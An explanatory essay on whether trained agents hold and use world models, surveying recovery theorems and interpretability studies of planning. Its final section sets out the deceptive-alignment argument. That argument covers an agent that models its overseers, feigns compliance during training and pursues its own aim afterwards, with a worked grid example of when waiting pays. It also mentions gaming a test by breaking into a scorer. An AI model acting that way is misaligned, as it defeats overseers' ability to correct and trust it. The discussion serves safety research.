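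More tries shrink the first part but not the second. Since c is always below 1, the limit never falls below the average regret. That makes sense, because an agent with a good average can still be entirely wrong about some transitions. In return, the theorem applies to agents that fail badly at a few things, as all real agents do.

Nayebi also has a different approach for agents that see only part of their environment. He has them bet on what they would observe if they carried out a given series of actions. Bets at even odds aren't enough to recover the probabilities, because they show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, not how much more likely. He constructs two environments in which the best bets are always the same even though the probabilities differ. So he varies the odds by letting the agent bet either on the observation or on a lottery with a known chance of winning.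 The point at which it starts to prefer the lottery reveals its estimate. With K different lotteries, the average squared error in these estimates is at most 2r + 1/(4K²), where r is now the average regret on these bets. If an agent makes no mistakes with ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.05.

Another of his theorems concerns memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. A robot that remembers which way it turned can bet correctly in both. A robot that has forgotten must treat the corridors alike, and whatever it does, its chances of winning in the two corridors average 50%, when it could have had 80% in each. That is a regret of 1 − 50 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. Nayebi's general formula says that average regret is at least

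q × c ÷ 2

where q is how often the agent faces a pair of histories that it has confused and that call for opposite bets, each at least γ away from a coin toss. In this example q is 1 and γ is 0.3, which again gives 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must therefore have a memory that keeps such situations apart, much as a set of beliefs about its location would.

This requirement covers only differences that the tasks test. If no bet depends on which corridor the robot is in, the robot doesn't need to remember it. The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent has every kind of causal knowledge. If each of two drugs cures half of all patients, you can't work out from those rates whether a patient cured by the first would also have recovered on the second. Nayebi proves that questions of this kind generally can't be answered from the transition probabilities recovered from an agent.

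### Agents that know their world in patches

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that agents with one low failure rate for all goals exist. They consider agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone, without memory or randomness. If such an agent is imperfect, there is some goal on which it achieves, say, only 90% of the best possible success rate. If it must achieve that goal seven times in a row, returning to the start each time, it achieves less than 48% (0.9⁷) of the best rate. After 22 rounds, it is below 10%. For any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the agent will exceed it.

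This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it weakens the claim that depth makes up for failures, because such an agent fails more often as the goals get deeper. An agent that maintains a tenth of the best success rate on every goal up to depth 5,001 would have to be nearly perfect on short goals. The argument doesn't cover agents with memory, although repeated small failures will presumably hurt many of them too.

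Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time. They use either-or questions whose answer depends only on the transition in question, and require a failure rate below a half on those questions alone. With N for the number of tries, the error for a certified transition is at most

1 ÷ [ 2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ) ] + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

Their method requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify anything. It can be used to audit an agent in a simulator or a well-studied environment, but not to explore an unknown environment through the agent. They also prove that behaviour can be misleading outside the certified transitions, because someone can construct a false model of the world that makes a poor agent look competent.

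In one of their tests, the agent had to find its way through a maze of 625 cells. It regularly took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions. But when the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the 2025 experiment, the agents planned using a model that the researchers had built in.

The table compares the four limits for a transition that happens half the time, with 25 tries:

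| Result | Agent | Failures limited on | Error with no failures | Error with a failure rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Doesn't randomise, sees the true state | Every goal up to depth n | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Cifuentes | May randomise, may see only part | Every goal up to depth n | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Nayebi | May randomise, sees the true state | The average over the questions | about 0.20 | about 0.48 |
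| Lu and colleagues | Doesn't randomise, sees the true state | Questions about one transition | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Nayebi's figures are averages over all transitions and leave out the small extra term. At 0.48, his limit is almost uninformative, so good average performance requires an accurate model only when the goals are long and the regret is low. Lu and colleagues report a similar advantage over the 2025 formula, 0.67% against 5.31% at n = 100. But their n counts tries, while the older formula uses goal depth, which is about twice as large. Correcting for this lowers the 5.31% to about 3.7%, which is still well above their 0.67%.

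### Containing a model without using it

All four theorems show that somebody could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent ever does so. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying they prove that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it.

Imagine a robot that chooses each action by looking it up in an enormous printed list, which has an entry for every combination of goal and history. If the entries are good enough, the theorem applies, and we can work out the probability for the sticking door from the entries for a few either-or goals. The robot itself only looks up one entry at a time, without predicting what the door will do or comparing anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't count a stored table as a model, so they would presumably say that this robot has none.

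A list like that would be impossibly long, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. Any real agent that handles so many goals must have a more compact way to produce its answers, and working them out from a model is the obvious candidate. This seems a good reason to expect capable agents to use their models, but it is a plausibility argument, not part of any of the proofs. Researchers need experiments that read a particular network's internal activity to establish what it does.

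The recovered model may also differ from the one the agent relies on, if it has one. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, to within the error, because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If an agent knew its environment well but planned badly, its failures would hide what it knows.

Extracting the model also takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. With 25 tries and an efficient search for the switching point, each probability takes about five questions, or about 10,000 in all. A city has far too many states to list, let alone to ask about every pair of them. Richens and colleagues hope that better versions of the method will help people check whether an agent is safe, but for now it works in toy environments.

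### Agents that can fail and try again

In each of these proofs, the agent must commit to a choice before it has tried anything. The robot presses red or blue first, and what the door does next determines whether it was right. If it could press red a hundred times, start again and press blue a hundred times, it could find the better button by counting its successes, without knowing the probability beforehand. In their discussion of how intelligence evolved, Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might have to solve such tasks without repeated attempts because a failure could kill it.

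Natural selection isn't under that pressure. A population in which half the animals are born to press red and half to press blue does no better at first than the robot with the coin, the case Cifuentes had to exclude. But the animals that press the wrong button die out, and the next generation mostly presses the right one. The population ends up making the better choice without any of its members having to predict it. If the goal changes, the process has to start again, and more animals die before most of the population presses the new right button.

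The same applies to a program that learns by trial and error, as long as people judge it by its final performance and let it practise each new task. The theorem about immediate goals also allows for such systems, because a long task with clear feedback at every step can become a series of short ones. Richens and colleagues accept that in environments too complicated to model, an agent will have to learn some things on the spot, only as fast as the environment responds. Brooks's claim holds up best where failures do little harm and feedback comes quickly.

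## Do networks trained without a model come to plan with one?

The theorems on recovering a model from an agent's choices do not establish whether the agent uses that model to choose. Researchers can try to find out by looking inside a particular network, and they have done this with programs that play board games, an agent that solves box puzzles, and language models.

### Reading a network and changing it

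A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before. These numbers are the network's activity. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some quantity from that activity. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score:

score for answer k = w_k · g

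where g is the activity and w_k is the list of weights that the probe has learned for answer k. Suppose the activity consists of just two numbers, (3, 1), and the weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right". "Left" scores 3 and "right" scores 2, so the probe reads "left".

In an intervention, researchers change the activity while the network is running to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If we add the weights for "right" to the activity, it becomes (3, 3). "Right" now scores 6, so the probe will read "right", but the intervention tests whether the network also turns right. Researchers can also set part of the activity to zero (ablation) or copy in activity from another run (patching).

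Only an intervention can show that a network uses the information a probe finds in it. You can work out a British car's age from its number plate, but changing the plate doesn't change the car's age. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the program's future outputs from its present activity, even though the program doesn't need to plan.

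Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change may disrupt any network, so researchers compare an intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size. And a network that responds to an inserted representation might never have produced that representation on its own.

### Othello and chess

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) traces interest in hidden planning partly to work on the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves and found that its activity represented the board, which it had never seen. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes could read the board from this activity, and that changing the represented board changed the network's behaviour. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, the network has a model of the present position, but neither result shows that it considers future moves.

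The network in Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, shows evidence of looking ahead. The program normally combines this network with a tree search, but the network can also choose moves by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested the network alone on tactical puzzles with one best line of play. Patching the activity at squares where later moves of that line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the first move. Cutting a single link through which the network passes information between squares also greatly changed the odds of the correct move.

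That study followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, so it found look-ahead but not search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, though how far it looks varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets". According to its subtitle, this happens because learned priors override the look-ahead.

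Leela isn't a clean test of training without a model, though, because its network learned from games played with tree search.

### A network that solves box puzzles

Sokoban is a better test because a good player has to think ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that does well at the puzzle game Sokoban. It has three layers, and its standard form runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The training is model-free, so nobody builds in a part that predicts the board. These networks still rivalled MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and they solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving.

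Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to read two things about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never"
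- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never"

Both concern the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the agent play the whole level. Each probe used the 32 numbers for one square of one layer to choose among five answers. It therefore had only 160 weights and was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. It did far better than a probe that received the picture of the board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for each square at that square.

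Together, the readings form arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. Several routes develop at once over successive rounds of computation, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one. In another, the network changes which target it chooses for a box.

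Bush and colleagues gave the agent 15 extra rounds of computation by making it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. Over those rounds, the plan that the probes read matched the agent's later moves more and more closely. By itself, this could mean only that the network was committing to a plan, without improving it, since the score compares the plan with what the agent went on to do, not with the best solution. But the network also solved more levels with the extra time. In snapshots taken during training, this benefit appeared at about the same stage as the two concepts.

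The interventions used levels designed to have a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route began. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

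| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five sets of weights over 200 levels. Results for the random weights varied widely on the agent's own route, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so random weights can sometimes divert the agent too. The real weights worked much more consistently. The weakest result is for the boxes in layer 1, but the difference between real and random weights in the final layer is hard to explain unless the network is using the plan.

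### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in another network of this type. They could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and 59 of them store parts of routes. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will move right.

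Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The first test erased more channels, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

Changing the channels directly also controlled the network's next move better than using probes. The success rate for the box channels was 86.3%, compared with 82.5% using probes, and for the agent channels it was 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. A probe can therefore read a plan correctly while relying partly on channels that only correlate with it.

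As a simplified example of the algorithm, suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The network first marks "push right" on square 1 and on square 4, from which a push would bring the box to the target. It then applies small patterns of weights, called "plan extension kernels", at every square. These spread the first mark forwards from 1 to 2 and the second backwards from 4 to 3, where the two halves of the route meet. Other kernels extend routes around corners, but their effect is weaker, so routes tend to continue straight.

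If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there. The kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so the mark on square 2 disappears, and then the one on square 1. A route around the wall can now replace the blocked one. The network thus abandons a dead end without pushing the box into it.

When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest is left. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Both routes were about equally strong at first, but soon only one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

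The kernels amount to part of a model. They encode where a push would take a box, and the network's negative values mark the moves that walls make impossible. Understanding the kernels gave Taufeeque and colleagues some control over the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, it could solve a 40-by-40 level.

It is less clear whether the network also searches. It develops several candidate routes and keeps the strongest, but a route's strength isn't a forecast of its reward, so the process is more like a race than a comparison of scores. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a forecast would be lower for a longer route, but the values in the channels don't reflect length at all. Short routes usually win because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network choose the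 longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, and say this settles whether such agents exist. I think that is fair if search is defined loosely, since the network considers alternatives, rejects some because of where they would lead, and acts on the one it selects. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more training runs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

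### Rhymes in Claude

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). They can write out a plan, but they might also plan in their internal activity, where nobody can read it directly. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of this, because a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may get stuck.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, used it to form hypotheses, and tested these on the real network. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the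 second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the wording in the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". Changing the features elsewhere in the text did not affect the rhyme. When "rabbit" or "green" was inserted at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One line that had originally ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

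So once the model has settled on an end word, it can use that word to write the rest of the line. How often it does this by itself is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or their copy of it lacked the right features. Across all subjects, they got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also isn't clear that the model searches. It had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but nobody has shown that it predicted how the line would turn out with each and picked the better one.

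### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen proposed a definition that makes such claims testable. A language model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation of that word which

1. causes it to produce the word later (forward planning), and
2. causes it to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and may need that representation to produce "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning. By contrast, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the next word.

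They tested sentences like this on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Parameters | When the right article is "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes right, more often as size grows | Many fewer active when it gets the article wrong |
| 14 billion | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active, whether it is right or wrong |

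The smaller models sometimes fail even when they can predict the coming word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

Switching off features such as "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times stronger improved the choice even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models write by default. Most of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen stopped the features from acting through other parts of the network, which counts against the objection that "accountant" might simply be associated with "an", with no planning involved. The models also seem to need intermediate features that represent the choice of article.

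This is planning one word ahead, and the results for longer-range planning were weaker. The largest Qwen-3 model whose internals the researchers examined completed couplets with a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When they replaced the internal features for one rhyme with those for another, the model used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had. So the model was planning forwards but showed little sign of planning backwards, which Claude did in the rabbit example.

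Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. During training, the correct text always precedes the word to be predicted, so a model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". They expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, as in reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network was trained that way.

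### Information that a model holds but does not use

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, on rhyming couplets. Their probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and in each family the signal was strongest in the largest model. Probe results alone don't establish planning, but if they did, these would suggest that it emerges as models grow.

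They then used patching. They ran the model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced its activity at one position with the activity from a line ending in "fear". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the model was using the information at that position. This table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer:

| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
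|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information it had stored at the line break. The other models retrieved the rhyme from the word "fright" itself each time they needed it. In that Gemma model, just five of the components that move information between positions carried most of the rhyme information to the line break.

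Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much. The experiment measures only the final rhyme, not whether the Gemma model also chooses the earlier words to fit it, which is Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a Llama model more than twice as large doesn't show the same effect. None of these studies examined the internals of the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable.

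### Good predictions from shallow rules

A network may also predict very well without learning what produces its data. Kepler predicted the planets' orbits from geometric patterns before Newton explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a star. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

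They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton's law,

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples, but its forces were poor. The researchers looked for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one set, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which makes no physical sense. A comparison program that received the true masses and distances arrived at Newton's law every time.

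*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says the reason for this failure is still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a different kind of network did recover the law of gravitation, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

They applied a similar test to Othello. They labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. If two games reach the same board by different moves, a network that represents the board should give them the same label. On this measure, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning from 20 million games, and a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. On telling different boards apart, the trained one scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Training on Othello had apparently taught the network to group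 boards that allow the same legal moves.

This need not conflict with the earlier finding that Othello networks represent the board, because the two experiments measure different things. The interventions changed the network's representation of the board during play, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network carries over to a new task after further training, which changes its weights. A network could track the board well enough to find legal moves without reusing that representation for other tasks.

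Kepler's ellipses are good enough for predicting where a planet will be next month. A planner needs more than a collection of local rules, because its search can reach unfamiliar situations where such rules are likely to fail, as the learned model of *Doom* did.

### Agents that lose track

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) examines a similar weakness in language-model agents. The agents kept a written record of the situation, used it to choose each action, and updated it after each step. This record was their "world model", and because it was text, the researchers could compare it with the true state throughout. In one environment, the agent had to move objects between rooms and containers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five things to keep track of, but never when it had 20 or more.

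In the failed runs near this limit, the agent's record had become seriously inaccurate before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases across three environments and two models, typically two steps earlier. In the object-moving task, the accuracy of the Claude agent's record fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% when it happened.

That suggests the agents were choosing sensible actions for a situation that no longer existed. It isn't proof, because Song and Cai didn't repair the record partway through to see whether the actions recovered. A task that overloads an agent might instead damage its record-keeping and its choices separately.

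They compare the collapse to water boiling, and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gradual decline. I'm not convinced, because a small loss of accuracy at each step is enough to cause a steep fall. If an agent has to get 40 steps right in a row, its chance of success is 67% when each step is 99% reliable, but only 13% at 95%. They also chose the object-moving task for their main experiments partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot test.

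The figures also don't clearly support the claim that stronger models collapse later. The estimated limit was about 19 things for GPT-4o mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B.

### Model, search and action in each system

The Sokoban network is the clearest case of a system that came to plan without a built-in model. The evidence for the others is less complete. In the table, "not shown" means the experiments didn't settle the question either way.

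| System | Does it have a model? | Does it search over the model? | Does it act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Partly: where pushes lead and what blocks them | Yes, by a race between routes | Yes: changing the plan changes the route |
| Othello network | Of the present board, though it may not reuse it for new tasks | Not shown | It uses the board to choose moves, without a known search |
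| Leela's network | Of future moves, in some positions | Perhaps: it considers several lines | Often, but other habits can override look-ahead |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Of possible end words, in about half the poems | Not shown: it had two candidates, but perhaps no comparison | It writes towards a planned word, without a known search |
| Qwen-3 (14 billion) choosing "a" or "an" | Of its own next word | Not shown | It uses the forecast to choose the article |
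| Gemma-3 (27 billion) writing couplets | Of the coming rhyme | Not shown | It uses the stored rhyme, without a known search |
| Larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models writing couplets | Probes can read the rhyme at the line break | Not shown | No use of the rhyme stored there |
| Orbit network | Of positions, but not of the forces behind them | No | It takes no actions |
| Agents with a written record | Yes, until there is too much to track | Not by design | They act on the record, even when it is wrong |

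## How is the distinction used to decide which systems are risky?

Song and Cai's agents lost track of their situation, but the main worry about AI risk is agents with accurate models, especially models that include the people in charge of them. Such an agent could predict which of its actions those people would stop, and delay those actions until the people could no longer stop it.

This is why many researchers treat planning on a model as a warning sign. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

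1. A system that evaluates actions on a model can succeed at something it has never tried.
2. If the model includes the people who oversee the system, it can predict which behaviour they would correct.
3. If the system also has an aim that they would not accept, it can behave well for as long as they might correct it and pursue the aim afterwards, with no earlier failure to give it away.
4. A direct-acting system can't do this, because it learns only from what happens, and would have to get caught in order to learn how to avoid it.

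The first two steps follow from having a good model. The third also needs an aim and some patience, which a model doesn't provide.

### Succeeding at the first attempt

The first step is easy to accept in ordinary cases, since a route planner can get a driver across a city she has never visited. It is less certain when the plan is to deceive people. When a search picks the best of many plans on a faulty model, the winner tends to be one that the model overrates, as the example of the hundred plans showed. A system that compared a thousand ways of escaping supervision might settle on one that works only in its model. Unlike a driver who takes a wrong turn, it may not get a second attempt if people catch it trying to escape.

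*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a detailed version of the argument that allows for a system misjudging when it can safely drop the pretence. While the system still makes such mistakes, training will catch some of its attempts and keep pushing its aim towards the intended one. Once it stops making them, most of that pressure disappears, and its aim at that point tends to persist. Foresight therefore protects a bad aim only after the system has become good at using it, and people may have a chance to notice the problem before then.

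### Models that include people

The second step depends on what the model covers. A chess program predicts its opponent's moves, but its model contains nothing about the programmer who could switch it off.

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, sorts AI systems into five levels by what they can anticipate. The lowest level consists of model-free systems such as DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games well but can't foresee that a move will lead to a dangerous situation. Systems at the second level have a model of their surroundings, and those at the third can also predict the effects of their own bodies, such as the swing of a heavy robot arm. Systems at the fourth level model other agents, including what people believe and intend. This may be essential for a robot that works safely around people, but it may also make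 a system better at deceiving them. Systems at the fifth level model their own minds and so know their own abilities and limits.

The argument from foresight requires something like the fourth level, and probably some of the fifth, because the system has to predict how people would respond to *its* behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways it could learn this. Training might teach it, because any information about what earns a good score helps the system earn one. The system might also work it out from its input. For example, a program that forecasts technology share prices might receive data on current AI research and learn from it how people train programs like itself. The system would need to know only what leads to corrections, not who makes them.

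Designers could try to withhold this information. That seems feasible for a program that pushes boxes around a grid, but much harder for a language model, because public text contains a great deal about how companies train and test language models.

### When waiting pays

A thought experiment from the same paper illustrates the third step. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine squares. Its designers want it to go to the top left corner, A, but its own objective is to reach the top right corner, B. It runs five times, and the first two runs are training. If it doesn't take the shortest route to A in a training run, the designers change its objective to theirs. Its objective then stays fixed for the last three runs.

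Suppose the agent knows all this and wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B straight away, the designers correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times, so it does better by pretending.

The result depends on how much the agent cares about later runs. Suppose it values each run at a fraction *g* of the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1, while waiting is worth

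g² + g³ + g⁴

When g is 0.9, this comes to about 2.2, so the agent waits. When g is 0.5, it comes to about 0.44, so the agent goes to B at once and the designers find out its aim. The two choices are equally good when g is about 0.68. An agent that cares only about the present run has g = 0 and will reveal its aim immediately, however good its model is.

Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions for what they call deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next correction. It must know, at least roughly, what its training rewards. And it must expect the threat of correction to end at some point, whether or not it really will. They admit it isn't clear when training would produce such a long-term objective, but they think it is most likely when the task requires one, for example because actions in one run permanently affect later runs.

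Only the second condition comes from having a good model. The thought experiment shows that the other two, together with an unwanted aim, would give a capable planner a reason to deceive. It doesn't show how often they occur together.

### Where a bad aim would come from

A system can use a model to predict what its actions would lead to, but the model doesn't give it a preference among the results, just as a road map doesn't give anyone a reason to go to the airport. For an AI system, that preference usually comes from training.

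Training can produce the wrong preference without anybody noticing. Suppose an agent is trained to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score equally well in training either way. The difference would show in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

Suppose, as another example, that a cleaning robot has learned to maximise the dust in its vacuum bag. It will clean floors well as long as floors are the easiest source of dust, but if it discovers that a potted plant contains more, it will vacuum up the soil.

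In a third case, a better model makes the behaviour worse. A robot might aim to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It would then keep the house clean, and people testing it would see only a robot that is keen to clean. If it learns where the dirt goes, it will lose its reason to clean and look for something that does destroy things.

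Hubinger and colleagues expect such substitutes to be common, partly because many objectives fit the training data and only a few would also work in other situations. This argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't choose among objectives at random. Their stronger reason is that aiming at a substitute often requires less computation than aiming at the intended objective. For example, it is much simpler for a child to dislike pain than to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later, which she would have to do if human beings cared only about spreading their genes.

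Modest aims can also cause trouble. An agent that aims only for a high score on a test might break into someone else's computer to find out how the scoring works.

### Does trial and error have to fail in public?

In the nine-square grid, an agent without a model can find out what happens at B only by going there. If it goes during training, the designers correct it, and it learns to go to A. It can't discover that the same trip would go unpunished in the third run. The fourth step is right to that extent, because the agent can't work out that it would do better to wait.

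However, the agent in the maze could behave in much the same way by following a simple rule, "go towards red", with no model and no search. Every door in training is red, so the agent goes wrong only afterwards. Demski, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, uses "treacherous turn" broadly enough to cover this. He applies the term whenever a system seems to perform well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals in use, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

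The kind of turn matters to anyone trying to prevent it, though it may not matter to someone the system harms. A single test maze with a blue door would expose the agent that follows the simple rule. An agent that wants red things, and knows that its designers are watching for this, would walk to the blue door and pass. Testers can find the first agent's fault by trying a wider range of situations, but this may not work on the second agent, because it adjusts its behaviour to the test.

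Trial and error leaves evidence of an agent's failures, but somebody still has to examine it, and the scoring has to count the behaviour as a failure. A training run may include millions of attempts, and a program usually scores them, so an agent can fail thousands of times in ways that would alarm a person without anybody looking at the recordings.

### Search for an explicit objective

If planned deception is the main danger, it makes sense to single out systems that can plan. Hubinger and colleagues do this by calling a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained system that does so is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Making its objective match the one its training rewarded is the "inner alignment" problem.

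Their example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap. The cap keeps the water in, but whoever searched through possible designs did the optimising. You can infer an objective from the cap's behaviour, but the only one that fits every situation is to behave like a bottle cap, which tells you nothing new. By contrast, if you infer from the maze agent's behaviour that it seeks red things, you can predict what it will do in a maze it has never seen.

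Systems that search are a particular concern because search works in unfamiliar situations. When circumstances change, a stored habit may stop working and leave the system harmless, but a system that searches can find a new plan that achieves its objective, even if that objective is wrong.

The paper also offers a simple model of when training would produce such a system. Suppose training has a total of P bits of optimisation power, in Yudkowsky's sense, and must prepare the system for N situations that each need a completely different response. Training can spend all its power on tuning those responses, or spend some of it, f(x), on giving the system an ability to search, which adds x bits in each situation as it arises. The power applied to each situation is then

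(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 bits and let f(x) be 10x², a cost invented for the purpose:

| Number of situations | Best value of x | Bits from tuning | Total bits per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The ability to search hardly helps with 20 situations, but with 200 it doubles the power available for each one, and the best choice is to put all the effort into building it. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model, and it assumes that building the ability takes the same effort however many situations there are.

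The distinction suggests which systems deserve a closer look. Perfect play at noughts and crosses needs only a few rules, so training on it does not favour a system that searches. Varied tasks do favour search, and so does a memory in which a system can keep intermediate results. Penalising slow answers should discourage search, although a system that searches anyway might then be more likely to pursue a simple substitute for the intended aim. One precaution would be to build many narrow systems instead of a general one.

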